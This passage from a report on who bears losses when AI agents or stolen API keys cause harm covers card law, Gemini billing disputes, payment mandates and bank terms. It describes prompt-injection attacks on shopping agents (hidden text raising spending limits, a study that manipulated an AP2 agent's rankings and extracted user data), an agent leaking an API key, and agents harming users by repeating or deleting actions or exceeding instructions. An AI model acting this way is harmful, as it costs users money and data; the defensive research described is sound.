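*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids part of this problem by holding back an agent's actions until it has checked the task as a whole. The agent edits a shadow copy of its files, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. If an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarizes it and prepares a Slack message, each step looks normal, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key and block it. In 45 test workflows that Chen and colleagues designed to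 end in a harmful action, Cordon stopped all 45, while a set of existing defenses stopped 14. After five scripted failures, it restored the local files well enough to pass all 15 checks that work could resume. But once Cordon has released a message, it can only record the release or help someone compensate for it. An outbox also works poorly for tasks in which the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

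### When the recovery does the damage

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work done after it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Longer undo periods make such conflicts more likely because other people have more time to build on the mistaken change.

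In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often agents do harm when they recover without a rollback system. They used recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed partway through. The runs came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. For example, the code might add an item to a cart and save an address, then crash before placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the code and runs it again, even though the first two steps have already taken effect.

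Of 143 such recoveries, 30 did harm, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. The rate of harm was 24.6 percent when weighted to represent the whole collection of runs, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4 percent. Twenty of the 30 repeated something already done, four deleted data and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from a shopping app. The rate was about 15 percent for models from 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent for older ones, but most of the newer cases came from one small model, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best agents.

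The usual protection against repeated actions is to give each operation an identifier, so that a service can recognize a second request for the same thing. In a small trial, Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to supply the identifiers. It didn't help, because the model tended to give a repeated operation a new identifier. They then worked out that comparing the contents of the calls instead would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But it would also have flagged calls that the agent needed to make, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

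Card networks have less trouble with this because they don't rely on the shopper or the shop to identify the payment. When an issuer opens a dispute, Visa requires it to identify the exact transaction in Visa's own records. Mastercard allows several partial chargebacks on one transaction, but their total can't exceed the original amount.

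## Who bears the loss when a credential is misused

When nobody can reverse a bad charge or API call, somebody has to bear the loss. For cards, the law and the networks' rules determine who that is. For API credentials, the provider's terms of service usually determine it, and they usually assign the loss to the customer.

Cardholders have the most protection when a stranger steals the card or its number. They have less when they have given someone else access, as people do when they let an agent shop for them.

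### Stolen credit cards

If a thief uses an American's credit card, a federal rule called Regulation Z limits the cardholder's loss to $50. The cardholder owes less if the thief obtained less than $50 before the issuer learned of the theft, and nothing for charges made after that. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the rule with its official commentary in *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*.

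The cardholder owes nothing for most online theft. An issuer can collect the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, such as a signature or a fingerprint. A thief who types in a copied number has not passed any such check, even if they also enter the expiry date and security code. If someone orders the $120 boots this way, the issuer or the shop bears the whole loss.

An issuer that wants the cardholder to pay must first investigate, for example by comparing the purchase with earlier ones or checking where the goods went. It can't reject a claim just because the cardholder has not filed a police report.

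Regulation Z protects businesses too. An issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organization's employees may agree on different terms with the organization, but the commentary rules this out for a business with only three employees.

### Stolen debit cards

A debit card takes money straight from a bank account, and a separate rule, Regulation E, covers it. The consumer's share of the loss depends on how soon they report it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes three tiers for a lost or stolen card:

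| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing a theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier thefts, plus everything taken from then until the report |

In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that a card is gone. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The consumer owes $50 of Tuesday's $100. Thursday's theft came after the two-day period, so the consumer also owes $450 of that $600, which brings the total to the $500 limit. The consumer owes the $450 only if the bank shows that a call by Wednesday would have prevented Thursday's theft.

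Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if a consumer writes the PIN on the card, according to the CFPB's commentary on Regulation E. Banks can't avoid the limits by contract either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the underlying statute forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights, and that network rules may add to the protection but can't reduce it.

According to Benton, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard typically provide that consumers owe nothing for unauthorized debit card transactions, with some exceptions. A bank that writes this promise into its account agreement can't charge the customer more than the agreement allows.

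### Issuers, merchants and European rules

The issuer and the merchant's side divide the rest of the loss under the network's rules. In a physical shop, whichever side has not adopted chip technology generally bears the loss from a counterfeit card. Online, the merchant usually pays for fraud unless it sent the customer through the issuer's identity check, in which case the issuer usually pays. A boot shop that skips the check to speed up checkout therefore takes on more of the risk.

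European law is broadly similar. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in Britain) if a card is lost or stolen. Unlike in the United States, a grossly negligent customer can lose the full amount.

Britain has gone further with bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. This kind of fraud is closer to the hijacking of an agent than card theft is, because the victims make the payments themselves.

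### The incentive argument

Protecting cardholders is partly about fairness, but it also gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers Through Accounts* (2025), Congress passed the 1978 law behind Regulation E partly to give companies that handle electronic transfers suitable incentives to guard against errors and fraud.

The best-known evidence comes from cash machines. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, compares American and British banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson argued that British banks became careless as a result and later suffered a wave of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud because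 they spent the money more effectively.

The argument depends on several premises:

1. The party that pays for fraud is able to prevent much of it.
2. It learns about the losses.
3. It can't easily pass them on to someone else.
4. The people it protects don't become so careless that they cancel out the benefit.

Card issuers satisfy the first two well, since they can decline a charge and cardholders tell them about the bad ones. The third is more doubtful, because issuers pass much of the loss from online fraud on to merchants, who know less about the cardholder's usual spending. The rule that shifts losses back to the issuer after an identity check partly corrects this. As for the fourth, cardholders who owe nothing still have some reason to be careful, because they have to notice the charge, report it and wait for a new card.

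Anderson's comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in more than their liability rules. Liability also doesn't guarantee that fraud will fall. American debit card losses more than doubled as a share of spending between 2011 and 2023, while Regulation E's limits stayed the same.

### Service terms for API credentials

API providers generally do the opposite and hold the customer responsible by default. The customer agreement of Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless Amazon caused it by breaching the agreement. A developer who leaves a key in public code may therefore owe the full cost of a stranger's use, while a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card is still protected by the $50 limit.

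Such terms usually also limit what the provider owes. Amazon's agreement generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, a business that pays $180 a month could recover at most $2,160, even if losing its database cost it far more. The harm can have little to do with the fee, as when PocketOS's customers lost their bookings.

A provider may still forgive a bill. But unlike a cardholder, a customer who depends on the provider's goodwill can't know in advance how much of a loss they will have to bear.

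### The $82,314 Gemini bill

Three developers with a small software business in Mexico usually paid Google about $180 a month for AI services. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used their API key to generate text and images with Google's Gemini models, which cost $82,314.44. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the developers feared paying even a third of this could bankrupt them.

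After discovering the charges, the developers deleted the key, disabled access to Gemini and turned on two-factor authentication. They also reported the theft to the FBI and asked Google for relief. A Google representative cited the company's "Shared Responsibility Model," which makes customers responsible for protecting their credentials. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the first reply suggested the charges would probably stand. Google had offered no adjustment when Maruccia wrote, and neither article reports a final settlement.

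In this case an outsider stole the key, and no AI agent made a mistake. A credential proxy might have prevented the theft if the key leaked from software that could have used a placeholder instead, but how the thief got the key is in dispute. The case matters for agents mainly because an owner whose hijacked agent ran up a bill would face the same kind of terms.

Larger thefts have happened since. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for credentials that give access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of the cases Google studied passed $100,000 in one day.

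### How other customers fared

Google's answers to similar complaints have varied widely. Johnson (2026) interviewed several customers for The Register in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* covers the Australian consultant Jesse Davies. Posts on Google's developer forum give other accounts: zanbezi's *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, and *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026).

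| Customer | Disputed charges | Reported outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Davies | A$25,673 (about US$18,400) | His bank credited the completed charges and the rest was waived | Tom's Hardware |
| Rod Danan, head of a job-search company | $10,138 | Google refused at first, then reimbursed him | Johnson |
| zanbezi | about €54,000 | Google refused | zanbezi |
| Customer of a Google reseller | about $19,000 | Still asking Google for an adjustment after 60 days | *Stuck for 60 days* |
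| Education start-up in India | about $80,000 | Google removed 75 percent, leaving about $20,000 | *Unrestricted API key* |

The table shows that similar losses can end very differently, but not how often Google grants refunds, because these customers spoke up after something had gone badly wrong. Google told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud, and reimbursed him and another customer only after The Register published their stories. It rejected zanbezi's claim because the requests came from zanbezi's own project. That reasoning would rule out almost any claim about a misused credential, since a service always receives such requests in the name of the credential's owner.

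The Davies case also shows a risk of using proxies. Davies says the attacker used his key without stealing it. The attacker found the web address of a small service Davies had published from Google AI Studio months earlier, and Google's own proxy added his key to each request the attacker sent. Davies had set a budget alert at A$10, but by the time he saw the alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card. Google charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support.

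### A bank dispute over an API bill

Davies's bank helped him because Google had charged a credit card. Card protection therefore covered part of a loss that began with an API credential.

Lúcio, who runs the website of his family's tire shop in Brazil, tried the same route, as he describes in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. On June 10, 2026, attackers made about 594,000 Gemini calls with a key he had created in 2021 to show a Google map on the site. Google's billing system kept raising the amount it would charge, and it charged his family's card four times in 31 minutes, for 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 reais (about $7,500 altogether). The payments stopped only when the card reached its credit limit and a fifth charge failed.

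Lúcio filed a dispute with the bank as a precaution and asked Google for a refund. Days later, he had spoken to three support agents but had no decision, and the card bill was overdue and accruing interest. He objected to refunds in Google credits, which he estimated would take the shop about five years to use. Another customer in the thread, who was billed £14,500, had received a partial refund from the bank while Google was still investigating.

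Bank disputes don't fit these cases well because the thief misused the API key, not the card. The customer had given Google the card and agreed to pay for usage, so Google could contest the dispute with its usage logs and terms of service. The bank may still side with its customer, but the $50 limit in Regulation Z doesn't clearly apply.

This route also works only if there is a card payment to dispute. The reseller's customer in the table said Google had already taken the $19,000 from the reseller's credit line. When an agent deletes a database or sends private email to a stranger, there may be no charge for a bank to reverse.

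### Whether Google had reason to prevent the charges

Customers could have prevented some of these losses by restricting their keys to the services they needed. Google could also have prevented some by pausing an account when its spending suddenly rose more than 450-fold, as the Mexican developers argued it should.

With the old Maps keys, Google was much better placed to prevent the harm. For years it had told customers to put these keys in their websites' public code. Joe Leon of Truffle Security told Johnson that Google later let the same keys access Gemini. Lúcio's key gained that access in December 2025, when he enabled Gemini for a different project, an internal tool for classifying tires. He says he got no warning that the old key would work for Gemini.

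If customers pay for stolen usage, a provider may earn money from a theft, which is the risk described in the incentive argument. Johnson reports that Google could automatically raise a customer's spending limit to as much as $100,000 once the account was over a month old and had spent $1,000 in total. Automatic increases are convenient for a growing business but dangerous after a theft. Google said it would keep the policy.

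But Google did take other steps. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that on March 16 Google began letting developers set monthly spending limits for Gemini projects. Google also told customers that the Gemini API would reject unrestricted keys from June 19. Bad publicity and the cost of refunds may have pushed Google to act, even though its terms put the loss on customers. PPC Land also notes that OpenAI had addressed the lack of hard spending limits long before, so competition can push providers to protect customers even where they aren't liable. It is hard to tell whether Google would have acted sooner if it had owed every victim a refund.

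Providers should not have to pay for everything an agent does with a valid credential, because they control only part of the risk. The developer chooses the agent and the credentials it can reach, and the company that trains the model influences how easy the model is to trick. If Railway had to compensate every customer whose agent deletes the wrong volume, it might ban agents or face false claims from people who deleted their own data. A narrower rule would make the provider pay for usage beyond a cap the customer set. The provider can measure and stop such usage, so the incentive argument supports this rule more strongly.

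### Commercial transfers under Article 4A

American businesses that send money by bank transfer have less protection than cardholders, and their situation is closer to that of an API customer. The rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. As Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains, an order that passes an agreed security procedure can bind the customer even if the customer never authorized it. The main steps are these:

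1. The bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password followed by a one-time code.
2. The bank receives a payment order in the customer's name and applies the procedure.
3. If the order passes, the customer generally has to bear the loss, provided that the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.
4. The customer can still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get access through the customer's staff, systems or other sources under its control.

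An API provider treats a valid key in much the same way. It checks the key and then regards the request as the customer's own, even if a hijacked agent sent it. The exception in step 4 would probably not help the agent's owner, because the attacker reached the service through the owner's system.

However, Article 4A lets a court examine whether the procedure was good enough for that customer. The court considers the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, and the other procedures the bank offered.

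In May 2009, thieves sent $588,851 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software gave the transfers unusually high risk scores, but the bank let them through without alerting Patco. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, lost $440,000 in a similar theft. It had turned down its bank's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each transfer, and in 2014 another appeals court ruled for the bank.

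Applying the same test to the Gemini cases would mean deciding whether a single key was enough protection for charges hundreds of times a customer's normal bill, and whether the customer had refused a spending cap. Neither question arises under ordinary service terms, so an API customer can be worse off than a business that sends bank transfers. Such a test would work better for sudden jumps in spending and a few dangerous operations than for every API call.

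### Insurance for AI agents

A company that can't pass a loss to its provider may try to insure against it, but ordinary business policies have become less reliable for this. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company's coverage may depend on whether its insurer added one.

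Cyber insurance is a more natural fit, but many policies apply only after a security failure or unauthorized access. Use of a stolen key meets that condition, but an agent deleting the wrong database with a valid token, as happened at PocketOS, may not, because nobody broke in. Prompt injection falls between these cases because an outsider caused the harm, but the agent was entitled to use the credential.

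Some companies now sell insurance for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has offered policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover claims against a business when its AI tool performs worse than expected. That condition is hard to apply to rare mistakes. If tests had shown that a model follows one hidden instruction in a thousand, an insurer could argue that a single costly case was within expectations. A policy that covers claims by others might not pay for the business's own lost data or unexpected API bill.

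The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another newcomer, combines insurance with audits of agents against a security standard. This could create the incentive that service terms often lack, because an insurer that pays for losses has reason to demand narrow credentials, spending caps and backups. Such insurance is hard to price because insurers have few recorded agent losses and the models change within months, whereas card issuers can estimate fraud from billions of past payments. Insurers facing such uncertainty tend to charge more, exclude more or pay only up to a low limit.

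Insurance also protects only those who buy it. A three-person firm that spends $180 a month on AI may never have considered a special policy. Even with one, it would have to pay the deductible, which is the first part of each loss. With a $10,000 deductible, for example, the tire shop would have received nothing for the $7,500 that Google had already charged to its card.

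## Card protections when an AI agent does the buying

Purchases by AI agents come close to a controlled test of the comparison between card tokens and placeholders. The issuer still screens each charge, chargebacks are still available, and the limits on losses from theft still apply. The main difference is that a language model, rather than a shop's fixed checkout code, now holds the payment token. The test is imperfect because the card networks have been changing their rules for agents at the same time.

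So far, payment tokens have been easier to adapt to AI agents than card protections have. The law protects cardholders against unauthorized charges, but someone who asks an agent to buy boots has authorized at least some use of the card. American law already has rules for cardholders who lend a card to a relative and later dispute the charges, and those rules often favor the bank.

### What the card networks issue to agents

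Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its program for purchases by agents, in April 2025. The program uses Agentic Tokens, which are network tokens tied to a registered agent. If a customer's agent used one to buy the $120 boots, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent registers it with Mastercard.
2. The customer adds a card in the agent's app, and the issuer checks the customer's identity.
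3. Mastercard issues a token for that agent to use within the limits the customer has agreed to.
4. The agent finds the boots and sends the shop the token.
5. Mastercard turns the token back into the card number and passes the payment to the issuer, which can see that an agent made it and then approves or declines.

A thief who copies the token gains little, and a customer who stops trusting the agent can cancel its token and keep the card.

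According to the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires any platform that lets users order through agents to register with the network. The platform must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A platform that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding its authority.

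These programs cover only the agents that join them. A customer can still type a card number or bank password into any agent, and doing so loses the token's protection. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted agents were getting into American bank accounts and that several large banks were rushing to contain the risk. JPMorgan Chase has since started blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

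### The exception for someone the customer trusted

Regulation E limits a consumer's losses on a debit card only for unauthorized transfers. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. If a consumer lends a debit card to a cousin for groceries and the cousin also buys a television, the consumer pays for the television. The consumer can avoid liability for the cousin's later purchases by telling the bank that the cousin may no longer use the card. The exclusion doesn't cover someone who obtained the card through fraud or robbery.

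Lawyers disagree about how closely an AI agent resembles the cousin. Goodwin calls it "largely settled" between customers and their banks that whoever hands over credentials, to a person or to software, is responsible for what follows, even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. But *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best." The group held a two-day symposium on the question in fall 2025 with banks, card networks, AI developers, regulators and consumer advocates.

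One source of doubt is that software is not a person, and the usual legal definition of an agent assumes someone who can owe duties such as loyalty and care. This doubt may not help the customer much. If the agent is only a tool, a bank can argue that the customer used it to make the payment. If the company running the agent counts as the person, the customer gave that company access. Either way, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer, and a signed instruction to an agent would make that easier.

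Prompt injection is harder to fit into these rules. When an attacker steals a token from the agent and uses it elsewhere, the customer never gave the thief access, so the ordinary limits should apply. When the attacker only leaves instructions on a web page, the agent the customer chose makes the payment. The customer could argue that fraud caused the payment, but the bank could answer that nobody obtained the access device by fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association raises the case of a compromised agent but doesn't resolve it.

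### Why credit cards leave more room

Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, has a different test. A charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Actual authority comes from what the cardholder told the agent, and implied authority from what those instructions reasonably include. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's conduct gives the shop good reason to believe the agent is allowed to buy. A shop that receives a valid token from a registered agent would seem to have such a reason. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

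A cardholder who benefits from the use of a card also has a weaker claim that the use was unauthorized. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone be a secondary user of the account. The court held that the cardholder could not claim unauthorized use, even if a third person had made the charges.

But Regulation Z also lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, whoever placed the order. The table applies both rules to four cases, including the Consumer Bankers Association's example of an agent that buys 500 apples instead of 5. The answers are likely readings of the rules, since the law on agents is unsettled.

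| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token from the agent's machine and spends with it | Unauthorized, so the loss limits apply | Unauthorized, so the $50 limit applies |
| The agent orders 500 apples instead of 5 | Probably authorized | Probably authorized, but the customer may be able to reject the goods and dispute the charge |
| Hidden text sends the agent to a fake shop, and nothing arrives | Unclear | Authority is unclear, but the customer can dispute the missing delivery |
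| The agent buys again after the customer tells the bank to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorized | Probably unauthorized |

Card networks add their own chargeback rights, including some for debit cards, so a debit customer may still recover money for goods that never arrive. The networks' promise that customers owe nothing covers only unauthorized transactions, so this protection also depends on whether the agent's purchase counts as authorized.

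An agent that chooses how to pay therefore also chooses which legal rights the customer has. If a shop offers 2 percent off for paying by debit card, an agent told to find the lowest price might save $2.40 on the boots and give up the stronger right to dispute the purchase. PYMNTS reports that 52 percent of consumers want to choose the payment method themselves when an agent reaches checkout on a $300 purchase. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may prefer the payment systems that crypto and AI companies are building outside the card networks, because they cost less, even though they may offer fewer protections.

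Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and similar British rules, a payment is authorized only if the payer agreed to it in the form arranged with the bank. The directive also lets payers recover some authorized card payments within eight weeks, but only if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone whose agent paid €400 for boots after a vague instruction might be able to use this rule. It wouldn't help if the agent had paid a normal price for boots the customer disliked.

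### Signed mandates

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer told the agent. A bank can see what the agent spent but usually not the conversation that led to the purchase. A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorized an agent to buy, and two technical standards are meant to make such records routine. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google.

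Both use digital signatures. The signer's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the text.

| Record | Who signs it | What the signatures show |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 Intent Mandate, for purchases while the user is away | The user | The user's key approved a description of the purchase and its limits in advance |
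| AP2 Cart Mandate, for purchases with the user present | The merchant and the user | The merchant offered these exact goods at this price, and the user's key approved them |
| Verifiable Intent, first layer | The issuer or another provider of credentials | This signing key belongs to the cardholder |
| Verifiable Intent, second layer | The user | The user allowed a particular agent to buy within certain limits |
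| Verifiable Intent, third layer | The agent | That agent chose this particular purchase |

The original version of AP2 also had a Payment Mandate, which showed the network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Verifiable Intent needs the third layer only when the agent buys on its own. Verifiable Intent also lets the user's side reveal different parts of the record to different parties, so the shop doesn't have to see everything the network sees.

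These records would settle some disputes quickly. If a user signed a limit of $120 and the agent paid $900, anyone can see that the agent exceeded the limit. A network that requires the user's signature can reject a payment from a thief who has copied the token but can't produce the signature. A mandate can also stop a hijacked agent from buying at a shop that isn't on the user's list.

A valid signature doesn't show that the user read or understood the mandate. An agent may draft the mandate from a conversation and then ask the user to approve it. If hidden instructions led the agent to raise the limit from $120 to $500, a user who taps "approve" without reading it has signed the attacker's figure. Showing the terms in an app that the agent can't alter would help only users who read them.

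A signature also doesn't control how the agent chooses among permitted purchases. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) attacked a shopping agent they had built on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They changed the agent's ranking of products and extracted private user data. Newer models are harder to hijack, so this result is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work today. But an attacker can manipulate a ranking without breaking any signatures. If the attacker's preferred boots cost $119 and the mandate permits them, the purchase passes every check.

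### A trip that fits the limits

A purchase can satisfy the mandate and still be useless, even when no attacker is involved. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with a one-hour layover in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. With some invented details, the example shows what each protection does.

A traveler in Paris signs a mandate for an agent to book a trip to Denver that lands by 9 p.m. on Friday, has at most one stop and costs no more than $700. The agent buys two separate tickets through Newark for a total of $640, with an hour between the flights and a landing at 7:40 p.m. The signatures are valid, the price is under the limit, and the issuer has no reason to suspect fraud. On Friday the traveler is still in line for customs when the second plane leaves. Because the tickets are separate, the second airline owes the traveler nothing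 for the missed flight.

The traveler could argue that the request obviously required a usable ticket. Goodwin finds this argument plausible, but the available protections don't fit it well. If the traveler used a debit card, they would probably bear the loss because they gave the agent access. If they used a credit card, they could dispute the charge, but both airlines operated the flights they had sold. The mandate makes the dispute harder to win because it records that the agent met every condition the traveler had set.

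The traveler could require at least three hours between flights in the next mandate. But the agent might then choose flights from two different airports in the same city, or a fare without a checked bag. Goodwin points out that nobody can list every contingency. Asking the traveler to review the final itinerary and its terms would catch more of these mistakes, but it would make the agent less convenient.

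A payment token has the same limitation. It could have stopped the agent from spending $900, and a chargeback would have helped if an airline had taken the money and canceled the flight. But the problem here was the agent's judgment, and neither the token nor the payment message contains the information needed to detect that.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express has proposed a protection aimed directly at mistakes by agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* presents a set of tools for agent developers, some of which became available in April 2026, along with terms for a future Agent Purchase Protection. A claim would have to satisfy the following conditions:

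1. The customer has an American credit card issued by American Express.
2. The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer tools.
3. American Express has received the customer's authenticated purchase intent from the agent, a record that serves much the same purpose as a mandate.
4. The purchase deviates from that intent.
5. The customer has first started a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

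The protection would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs the error directly caused. American Express may refuse fraudulent claims and claims where it can't verify the customer's intent because the customer used subjective words (its examples are "best" and "really nice"). It can also change the terms at any time. Customers could still use the ordinary dispute process.

Applied to the boots, the terms would probably work like this:

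| Authenticated intent | What the agent buys | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof boots in size 10, at most $120 | Size 9 boots for $110 | Covered, if the customer first tries to return them |
| Waterproof boots in size 10, at most $120 | Ugly boots that meet every condition | Not covered, because nothing deviates from the intent |
| The best boots under $120 | Badly reviewed boots for $119 | American Express may refuse |
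| The best boots under $120 | Excellent boots for $135 | Probably covered, because anyone can check the price |

The missed connection would probably not qualify, because the two tickets met all the signed conditions. If the agent had booked the trip for Saturday, the traveler would have had a much better claim.

This would still go further than the federal rules, because customers could be compensated for an agent's mistake even though they had authorized the agent. American Express is better placed than most banks to offer this protection because it both issues cards and runs its own network. It can therefore see both sides of many payments and decide which agents to register, and it could remove an agent that makes too many mistakes from the program.

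American Express doesn't seem to have started the protection yet. The company first used its agent tools to let cardholders pay through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in November. The wallet began reaching Plus subscribers in early December, according to Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026), which mentions the card's usual benefits and protections but no separate cover for agent errors. In October, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) described the related system for checking a customer's intent as still in development.

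ChatGPT Wallet also avoids part of the problem by asking the user to check the cart and confirm every purchase, which gives the user a chance to notice the wrong size or an order for 500 apples. Confirmation works less well for harder-to-see mistakes, such as a short connection, which many travelers would overlook. A user who has confirmed an order would also have more trouble blaming the agent.

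### Terms that make the customer pay

Some banks use their customer agreements to assign liability for AI agents' transactions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms for outside AI tools, effective November 24, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the agreement as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification." The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent stayed within the customer's instructions, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays a Wired report.

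Wells Fargo's clause makes an exception for protections required by law. A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E anyway, so the clause should matter most where the law is unclear, such as when an agent acts beyond its instructions.

Other banks restrict agents' access to accounts. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can give some services read-only access, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Citi also changed its terms to treat transactions by AI as approved by the customer, according to The Korea Daily. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

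The banks also have reason to be cautious because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays interest. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay none. Albu cites an estimate from the investment company Apollo that paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. So their restrictions aren't good evidence of how much they expect to lose to agents' mistakes.

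No American authority seems to have settled the liability question. In June, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, said the agency wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance this year. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

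In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers also see potential for lawsuits.

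### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

The case for making the user pay is that the user chooses the agent, instructs it and can set its limits. This is reasonable when someone asks for "nice boots" and dislikes the result, but less so when the agent ignores a clear instruction, because the user can't inspect or repair the model.

Merchants now often bear the loss, at least for disputed credit card purchases. Goodwin warns that a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to present the complaint as a failure of delivery or acceptance. Too many chargebacks can also lead to penalties or cause the acquirer to drop the merchant. A large shop can negotiate a contract that passes such losses to the agent's platform, but a small one may lack the bargaining power.

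Some merchants are restricting purchases by AI agents. Amazon has blocked purchases by Muse, Meta's assistant, and United Airlines has announced it will limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily.

Banks must reimburse unauthorized payments, and customers are used to calling them when a purchase goes wrong. But the Consumer Bankers Association argues that banks may have little information about what an outside agent did or why. If the same flaw made thousands of agents buy the wrong product, the resulting disputes could overwhelm a system designed for human shoppers. Issuers can still screen for suspicious charges, though agents make some of the signals they use less reliable.

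Others would put more of the loss on AI companies. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, has said that developers should also bear responsibility for accidents with their agents, according to The Korea Daily. In November, a New York enforcement attorney argued on a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the panel also discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, and the concern that a simple shopping task could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase required.

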